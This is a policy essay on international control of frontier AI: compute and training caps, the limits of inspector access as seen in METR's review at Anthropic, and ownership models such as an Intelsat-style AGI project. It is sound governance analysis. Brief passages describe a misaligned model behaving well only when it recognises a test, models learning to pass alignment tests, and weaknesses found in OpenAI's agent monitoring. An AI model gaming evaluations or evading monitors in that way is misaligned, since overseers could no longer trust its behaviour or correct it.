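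Governments would first locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The rule also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and treats chips in separate places as one cluster if fast connections link them. These details are meant to stop an owner from passing off one large cluster as many small ones. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. As tamper-resistant devices improved, the coalition would hope to need fewer inspections and allow more uses.

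The draft sets separate limits for training:

| Operations used | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

Reinforcement learning counts towards these limits, so developers could not evade them by moving work out of pretraining. The ban would be strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

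The 16-chip rule protects some of these limits much better than others. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster is poorly suited to a forbidden run from scratch. But they would reach 10²² in less than three weeks and 10²³ in about six months. The owner of a small, lawful cluster could therefore carry out a run without the required approval, or train a published model further than the rules allowed. Because the cluster's chips would not be monitored, inspectors would have to rely on informers and other intelligence to detect either violation.

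The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues. They want to restrict research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or undermine the monitoring, because better algorithms would otherwise keep reducing the size of the clusters that inspectors have to find. Applications such as self-driving cars would stay lawful. Inspectors would interview researchers and check whether medium-sized training runs used methods that were not on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors would still have to recognise such a method, and in 1946 atomic inspectors were expected to fall behind in recognising new methods.

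Under this draft, governments and companies would keep their chips, and no international body would train models. Even so, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove it. The consultants of 1946 wanted an unlicensed mine to be an equally clear signal, but thought this required an international monopoly.

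The draft gives much less protection against a government that breaks the rules openly. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place could make the warning time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft keeps the chips and relies on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt the violator's project.

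### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Inspectors who examine a training run closely enough to verify it may also learn how to copy it. A company's training methods would be valuable to its competitors, and a military data centre may hold secrets unrelated to AI research. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Vaynman and Volpe expected this problem to make military AI especially hard to cover by treaty.

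Several proposals are meant to let inspectors check a company's claims without seeing its confidential information. A secure processor could report whether a chip's memory matched the declared job without revealing the contents. Inspectors could test a finished model in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area, available on Nvidia's chips, in which only approved code can run. The company supplies the model's weights and inspectors supply the test. Inspectors receive the score, but neither side sees what the other supplied. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tested weights were the same as those in the company's product.

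*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected basic versions of this soon but warned that existing chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state. Rivalry between states adds another difficulty, since Chinese officials would have to trust an American chip not to leak their secrets, and American officials would have to trust that Chinese engineers had not altered it. Traffic limits avoid some of this problem because both sides can inspect a cable. Simpler methods may therefore be easier to agree on, even if they reveal less about what a cluster is doing.

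Inspectors could also lose the secrets they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported two attacks on its systems in 2026. In March, thieves stole a digital key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. An international inspectorate that held secrets from every leading laboratory would be a much more valuable target.

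### What METR learned at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what a company may let outsiders see when it agrees to a visit. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

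During the same period, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

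Through this access, METR learned things that the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a confidential version, putting the speed-up at a factor slightly under two but saying it could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

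The public could see much less of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. The IAEA, by comparison, publishes its estimate of Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. That figure does not help anyone enrich uranium, but a measure of how well a training method works may help a competitor choose one.

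In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's report without redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should go further and subpoena the company.

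Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Compute should be the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to verify, so the obstacle was permission rather than technology. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. A treaty inspectorate would need a right of entry that did not depend on the company's goodwill, and its member governments would have to agree in advance on which evidence they could see.

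### Evaluators inside the companies

American legislators are considering whether to make this kind of access compulsory. In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The bill would require developers of frontier AI to have safety frameworks and report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

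A resident evaluator can notice what a visitor would miss, such as a team that suddenly stops talking about its work or a cluster that disappears from the internal schedule. Resident evaluators employed by the government could also hold security clearances, which would let them follow a project into military use. But residents could come to depend on the company for their information and perhaps for their next job. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

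Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a different bill, which Anthropic has circulated. Independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. The companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This system would probably be quicker to staff than a government inspectorate, but evaluators who need repeat business have a reason not to offend their clients.

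Neither bill would do much to reassure another country. An American official stationed at OpenAI could tell Washington what the company is doing, but Chinese leaders would have no more reason to believe the official than the company. An international agreement would need foreign or international staff in the same offices, where the most sensitive secrets are kept. Each government could reasonably ask for the same access that it gave.

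### A model's abilities and aims

With enough access, inspectors could establish how many chips a site has, whether they have moved, and whether there was time to use them for a forbidden run. A model's abilities are much harder to determine, because a test shows only what the model did on that occasion, not the most it could do with better instructions, more computing time or further training.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its results were still uncertain. It estimated that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which means almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which means nearly a tripling of the rate. Anthropic's models had also come close to the maximum score on some tests, which left less room to measure improvement. Publishing the redacted evidence might not resolve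 the uncertainty, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Inspectors would know least about a model's aims. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to pass the tests.

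A company may be as uncertain of its AI model's aims as an inspector is, so it could answer an inspector's questions honestly and still be wrong. Full access to the weights would not resolve this, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from them. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem. A plutonium sample has the same isotopes whoever measures it, and the concern about intentions in 1946 was about those of a plant's owner.

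Inspectors could instead watch what a model does in use. Companies already try to monitor their own AI agents, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. Outside inspectors would also have to monitor every running copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside a highly secure data centre and watching that site closely. This would work only if nobody had already taken a copy.

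## What would international ownership of frontier AI look like, and who would control it?

METR saw Anthropic's training records because Anthropic allowed it to. An international body that trained the most capable models itself would have such records from the start, and nobody could redact them. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the 1946 idea of an international monopoly, partly because they think it would need less intrusive monitoring than the main alternative.

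Under verified limits, the alternative to international ownership, governments and companies keep their own computing but accept a cap on what they train. Inspectors have to examine large training runs to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. If only one international body has enough compute for frontier training, inspectors mainly have to check that nobody else is assembling a large cluster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the body could secure this position by controlling the supply of advanced chips, as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. Other people could still write code and analyse data.

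They also expect the joint project's size to deter competitors. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, the project might get so far ahead that other great powers would see no point in racing it. A cap could have the opposite effect, because holding the leaders back keeps their competitors close behind.

How much monitoring international ownership would avoid depends on how much the body takes over. If companies keep large clusters to serve their customers, somebody would still have to check how the chips are used, and hidden clusters would be as hard to find as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon, a head start would not be enough and the world would need verification anyway.

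They also worry that governments would hand part of their security to an organisation that might seize power, or that a few states might capture and use to shut out the rest. Countries in the Global South would hesitate to trust richer ones with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which arrangement would work best. They rate a non-proliferation regime, in which the leading powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, as the most feasible.

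The risk of capture depends largely on who has the votes. One detailed proposal takes its voting rules from an organisation that ran communications satellites.

### Intelsat's owners and their votes

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the research organisation Forethought, describes how Intelsat worked. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

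Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On a few subjects, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

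Early Intelsat was close to a monopoly. The founding agreements did not allow separate regional systems, and Intelsat carried nearly all international satellite traffic for more than a decade. But armed forces launched their own satellites, and the Soviet Union set up a small rival network in 1971.

The 1964 terms were temporary. The United States accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick agreement and control of early decisions. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

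### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this model to AI. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to continue the work, but the note includes a draft treaty specific enough to test.

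The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but it would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. China, other countries and companies could buy stakes later, but the companies would have no vote.

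The project would own the models. One or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build them under contract, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ operations and lets the project change it. All the hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could reach that threshold in about 17 days, on the earlier assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. The threshold is a thousand times higher than the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

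A member could still cross the line with the project's approval, but it would have to let outsiders verify that its model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues hoped a monopoly would avoid this kind of intrusive inspection, and inspectors could not do it by counting chips.

Countries that stayed out of the project but did not train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that trained frontier models anyway would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty would therefore bind members to the ban, while other countries would only have incentives to comply. If China preferred its own programme to the benefits, the project would still have a monopoly among its members but would have to compete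 with China.

### Counting the votes

Forethought divides the equity, and with it the votes, as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

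The founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If nobody else supported a proposal, all nine would have to agree. For example, if the eight smaller founders had equal shares of just under 2 per cent each, a single no vote from one of them would reduce the total to about 65 per cent and the proposal would fail. With support from other countries, a proposal could pass even if some founders voted no, but the United States would always need at least five other founders. Everyone except the United States has a combined 48 per cent, so nothing could pass if the United States opposed it.

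The smaller founders get most of their influence from the rule about founders. Any four of them could block a major decision, even if together they held only a few per cent of the equity. Under this rule, New Zealand would count as much as the United States. China, by contrast, could buy all the equity on sale and still be unable to block a major decision by itself.

However, the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that version, if friendly governments bought 15 per cent of the equity, the United States could make major decisions with them and ignore the other eight founders.

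If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the American position would strengthen further, because company shares would carry no votes and the American share of the remaining votes would rise. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of full membership. The next table shows the American share of votes in each case, assuming that the project counts only voting equity.

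| Who buys the 23% | Countries in good standing vote | They do not vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | 52% | 58% |
| Companies and individuals | 68% | 78% |

In both bottom-row cases, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. The same could happen at the start, before anyone had bought the remaining shares. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carried a vote, or by keeping the rule about founders.

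Control also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft's list includes the choice of contractor, limits on the aims developers give the AI, deployment, the release of model weights, enforcement and changes to the treaty. It omits starting a training run and setting the price of access. The United States could presumably order a larger run on its own, unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, ruled it out.

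A vote on deployment may come too late to serve as the main check. The most important early use of a powerful model may be inside the project, helping to build its successor. Unless the treaty counted that as deployment, the other founders might not vote on the model until it had already done this work. Enforcement also requires two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any action against itself.

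MacAskill's project would be internationally owned, but the United States would have far more control than its partners. It could make most decisions alone and block all others, while its partners could only block proposals on the listed subjects. In Urenco, by contrast, the three governments have equal votes and each has a veto.

That would still give allied governments more say than they have today over OpenAI or Anthropic. MacAskill defends the American majority on these grounds, arguing that the most likely alternative is American dominance without partners. The terms would also be temporary, as Intelsat's were. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, and by 2045 at the latest.

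The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on renegotiation. In 1964 the Europeans expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they had good reason to accept poor terms and renegotiate later. An American lead in AI might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. Its partners would also be renegotiating after the project had produced the technology they were worried about.

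### A partnership without the United States or China

Smaller powers could instead build frontier AI together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing but too little of each to reach the frontier alone. They argue that these countries must otherwise either fall behind or depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier could restrict or withdraw.

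The partners would pool their compute, researchers and data, and concentrate the work at a few core sites. Member governments would oversee appointed managers, who would run the project with considerable independence. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to set the voting rules and decide whether to license the models, offer them through a central service or publish them. They suggest that each member's access could depend on how much it contributed.

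Like Urenco, the partnership is meant to give its members independence. It would not stop anyone else from training frontier models. Members might gain some bargaining power in talks on AI rules, but a new laboratory near the frontier would also be one more competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would encourage others to compete on safety.

It is doubtful that the partners could keep up. In an October 2025 count of known clusters, the United States had almost 14 times as much AI compute as the other six G7 members combined. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, or about half a million in all. That is less than a third of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, though newer chips would narrow the gap. The blueprint relies on better methods to make up the difference, and cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close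 to the frontier for less money.

It also depends on researchers coming home. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, and a shared laboratory would have to persuade them to give up their salaries and their access to far more chips than it would have.

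European governments have agreed to try something similar on a small scale. The European Future AI Lab, a joint venture with private companies, is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial funding is just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost about $11 billion to build in 2027, though they warn that such projections are unreliable.

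### Ownership through shares

Under another model, open global investment, companies would go on developing AI, and people, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy their shares. This model needs no new international body. The host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. It could license a single company or let several compete.

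The present system is fairly close to this. Investors in many countries own shares in Alphabet and Meta, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Supporters see this as an advantage, because company law already exists and courts know how to apply it, whereas governments might take years to negotiate a treaty. They also argue that it would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the roughly 96 per cent of people who live elsewhere. But people can buy shares only if they have money to invest, and the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth.

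A share of the profits also may not bring much control. Companies can give some shares more votes than others. If founders own 10 per cent of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founders outvote everyone else by 100 to 90. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has votes but no economic stake. A foreign government could own a large part of such a company and still be unable to change what the company trained.

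The host government can forbid a product or stop its export whatever the shareholders want. Foreign owners would be in a similar position to Iran at Eurodif, where it had a stake in the plant but no right to the uranium. The owners would also be investors rather than a body answerable to several states, so this would not be international ownership in the sense used for atomic energy. A government could buy shares while running a rival programme.

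| | Who owns the models | Who builds them | Ban on others | Who has the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly of Emery-Xu and colleagues | International body | International body | Yes | States, under international rules |
| Intelsat for AGI | International project | Companies under contract | For members; others lose benefits | States, by equity, with an American majority |
| Middle-power partnership | Partnership, on terms its founders choose | Partnership's own laboratories | No | Founders decide |
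| Open global investment | Companies, and so their shareholders | Companies | Only if the host government imposes one | Shareholders, within the host's laws |

### A sole owner could become too powerful

If one organisation has the only frontier models, everyone else has to trust whoever runs it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

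The argument is that the project's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed and would probably keep the final say. If the AI improved itself very quickly, the project might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. It could still choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought stresses that this depends on how fast and how concentrated AI progress is, which nobody knows. Slower progress or close competitors would make such dominance much less likely.

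An international project would be more dangerous than a national or private one in one respect, because it would be harder to restrain. A government can take over a company that becomes too powerful. Other countries can threaten a government that runs its own AI project, or refuse to sell it the machines it needs to make chips. A consortium that included the main chipmaking countries would be much less exposed to such threats, because its members would control the supplies and have more military force together than any of them has alone.

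Forethought nevertheless prefers several governments to one, because the partners could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Each government would also fear the others and so insist on safeguards when it joined. This argument is persuasive if the members have similar power, but weaker if one holds a 52 per cent share, because its partners could then block only certain decisions. MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover, such as installing kill switches and dividing the model weights among the founders.

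Another reply, from Emery-Xu and colleagues, is that an international body might have no armed forces with which to dominate anyone. That argument was reasonable for an atomic agency with plutonium but no bombers, but it is less reassuring for AI, which might help its owner acquire weapons or disable other people's.

Several competing companies, or a middle-power laboratory alongside the American ones, would spread power more widely than either kind of monopoly, but would leave each developer less time for caution. MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because the project could then pause for a few months at a critical stage without a competitor overtaking it. People who fear a dictator more than a badly controlled AI system will tend to prefer competition to a single owner.

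### A sole owner could become slow or incompetent

Government projects with many members often move slowly, and Forethought lists bureaucracy as one of the main drawbacks of its proposal. A slow project could fall behind a rival outside the agreement, and an incompetent one could lose control of its AI, with no competitor to show a better way. A larger membership would also make secrets harder to keep, as Urenco's partners discovered after Khan copied their centrifuge designs.

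Intelsat is the best counterexample. Its founders signed their agreement two years after Congress passed the law that made it possible, launched a satellite the next year and covered every continent by 1969. But the other countries joined a project that was already under way. The technology was mostly American, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before they signed.

MacAskill's project would try to repeat this by hiring a company that already knew how to build frontier models and by letting the United States settle most questions alone. Both measures would speed up the project but weaken the other members' control. Requiring more of them to agree would have the opposite effect. Even Intelsat's 60-day limit on deadlock might be too long for a project whose models improved substantially every few months.

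The contractor could be as hard to control as the largest shareholder. Its engineers would know how the models worked, and the member governments would rely on them to explain what was safe. Intelsat's members eventually replaced COMSAT, but the handover lasted until 1979, fifteen years after they founded the organisation.

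## What would stop a host country from seizing an internationally owned facility?

The owners of an international project can replace a contractor, as Intelsat's members eventually did, but they cannot change the country their plant stands in. The host government controls the roads, the police and usually the electricity supply, and legal title would not stop it from sending soldiers to seize the plant.

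### Strategic balance

Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Atomic Development Authority to defend its own plants. They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. They relied instead on what they called a strategic balance, in which the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have similar ones on theirs. The treaty would probably have to fix the distribution in advance. The same arrangement would protect members if the Authority or the United Nations fell apart.

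In 1946 the working plants were in the United States. The consultants thought other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes, and would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants inside their own borders. The dangerous plants would therefore be allocated among countries for strategic reasons, even if others needed the electricity more. Each host could choose the site within its territory, so it could pick one that its army could easily hold.

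Other measures would slow down a government that seized a plant anyway. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it economically could, store as much as possible in denatured or dilute form, and choose plant designs that were hard to misuse. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that, with these measures in place, a government would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war. Other governments could use that time to prepare, because the seizure would be an unmistakable warning.

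The estimate was for a militarily important number of bombs. A first bomb could come much sooner if the plant held plutonium metal, because a fully prepared government could shape the metal into bomb components in about a week. The scheme's safety therefore depended heavily on keeping stocks small, especially once denaturing had failed for plutonium.

### Five plants

Suppose five countries each host one of the Authority's plutonium plants. The figures here are invented, apart from the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Each plant has 24 kilograms in stock, enough for three bombs, and makes another 8 kilograms a month. After a seizure, each kilogram takes six months to become part of a bomb. From the sixth month on, a government that has seized its plant therefore has:

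bombs after t months = [24 + 8 × (t − 6)] ÷ 8

Country A seizes its plant, and the other four governments take two months to decide to seize theirs. A has its first three bombs in month 6. The others have three each in month 8, when A has five. For those two months, A is the only one of the five with bombs. After that it stays two bombs ahead of each of the others, which is what one plant makes in two months, though together they have far more. The consultants' argument works fairly well if the plants are equal and the other governments respond promptly.

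It works less well when the countries differ. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | A's first bombs | The others' first bombs | A's total by then | Total for each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five are equal | Month 6 | Month 8 | 5 | 3 |
| A needs 3 months to make a bomb, the others 12 | Month 3 | Month 14 | 14 | 3 |
| A's plant holds 120 kg, the others' 24 kg | Month 6 | Month 8 | 17 | 3 |
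| A's plutonium is metal, ready in 1 month; the others need 6 | Month 1 | Month 8 | 10 | 3 |

Unequal industry does the most damage. In the second row, A is the only country with bombs for eleven months, even though every country has the same plant and stock. A country with a weapons laboratory like Los Alamos would be in A's position, and a country with a plant but no weapon designers would be in the others'. In the third row, A has more bombs in month 8 than the other four countries combined, but they would overtake it by month 10 with their four plants.

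A treaty that only counted plants would not account for these differences. To create a balance, negotiators would have to estimate how many bombs each host could make by a given date, which depends on skills that governments keep secret. They could reduce the danger by keeping stocks low. If all five storerooms were empty, A would have only one bomb in month 7 and three in month 9, when the others got their first. It would still be two ahead, but would have far fewer bombs to threaten the others with while only it had any.

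The example also depends on the other four governments acting. If they wait to see whether A intends to build bombs, each month they wait adds a month to A's lead. A country with no plant has to hope that a friendly host will respond on its behalf.

### A deterrent and a head start

Strategic balance deters seizure by making the reward small, but it also gives every host a plant that it might have taken years to build. In the letter introducing the work of Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country, leaving aside Britain and Canada, had the industry, scientists and ore to develop atomic weapons within five years. A host that seized one of the Authority's plants might need little more than a year. The plan would therefore have made a bomb programme quicker to complete, although easier to notice.

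The plan relied on other countries responding to a seizure by seizing the plants on their own territory. If A takes its plant, the other four have to take theirs to keep up, and within months there are five nuclear powers and no Authority. Fear could lead to the same result even if nobody wanted a war. In the equal case, a government that expects its neighbour to seize a plant can act first and be the only nuclear power for two months. If it waits, its neighbour gets that lead instead. The consultants expected the United States to seize plants too, and wrote that a warning would give Americans time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare" (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

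American officials at the time worried more about the balance itself. Wu reports that Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, objected that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be stronger. Dividing atomic plants equally would not have made up for the difference in armies. Acheson wanted the United States to keep its lead until the early stages had shown whether other countries were acting in good faith.

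The consultants accommodated this concern. At least some of the plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the United States "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. For the Soviet Union, this meant that its main rival would have the most to seize for years. The UN commission later endorsed the idea of balancing facilities among countries, but the talks collapsed before the countries had agreed on their shares.

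### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, Europe's largest with six reactors, shows that international staff can work in a plant that an army has taken. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026), and IAEA staff have worked there under the occupation since that year. The case differs from the one the consultants feared, because the plant belonged to Ukraine and a foreign invader took it.

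IAEA inspectors have kept track of the nuclear material at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. Ukraine told the agency on 4 March that it had lost control of the material there. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), cameras, seals and automatic monitors in Ukraine were still sending all their data to the agency's headquarters in the summer of 2025. Inspectors also checked stocks in person, and the agency found no sign that anyone was diverting material to weapons. This was a fairly easy test of inspection, since Russia already has thousands of nuclear weapons and little use for the plant's fuel.

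The agency has also arranged local ceasefires so that workers can repair the Zaporizhzhia plant's power lines. The reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs electrically powered cooling. The plant lost all outside power for the ninth time in July 2025 and for the 28th time on 25 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). A ninth local ceasefire took effect on 5 December, and workers completed the repairs needed to restore the supply, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

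But the agency could not make the Russian troops leave, although its member states repeatedly called for their withdrawal and its board refused to recognise Russia's claim to own the plant. In June 2025 the IAEA team learned from the plant that Russia's nuclear regulator would inspect two reactors whose Ukrainian licences were about to expire, as a step towards issuing Russian licences. Ukraine's ownership has not affected who runs the plant, and ownership by an international body probably would not have either. Euratom, which handed over its title when Britain left, has never had to defend that title against military seizure.

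The IAEA's staff also could not see everything they wanted to. In July 2025 they asked to visit a training centre after a reported drone attack, and the plant refused. An IAEA statement on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, says that the agency's teams have had no access to the plant's switchyard for several years. In September 2026 the European Union complained that Russia was still detaining Ukrainian employees of the plant (*EU Statement on Agenda item 7*, 2026).

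Foreign observers did not keep the fighting away either. A drone hit the turbine hall of one reactor unit on 30 May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine's nuclear sites* (2026). In the summer of 2025 the IAEA had at most 14 people at five Ukrainian nuclear sites, fewer than even a token guard. The seizure was as clear a signal as the consultants could have wanted, yet more than four years later Russia still held the plant.

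### Seizing a data centre

The consultants' remedies would work less well for AI. They relied on a government needing a year or more after a seizure to make a useful number of bombs. A government that seized a working AI cluster, with a model already loaded and staff who were willing or forced to help, could use it the same day. It could also copy the weights secretly without seizing the building, so nobody would be warned. Keeping stocks small would offer little protection, because a thief with one copy of the weights could run as many copies as the available chips allow.

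In other ways a data centre is less worth seizing than a nuclear facility. Plutonium keeps for decades, whereas chips fail and newer ones overtake them, so a host that lost its foreign suppliers would gradually fall behind. A data centre also needs constant power and cooling, which outsiders could cut off without risking a nuclear accident. But the host usually controls the power and water for a site on its own soil, and could even threaten to shut the site down to put pressure on the owner in an unrelated dispute.

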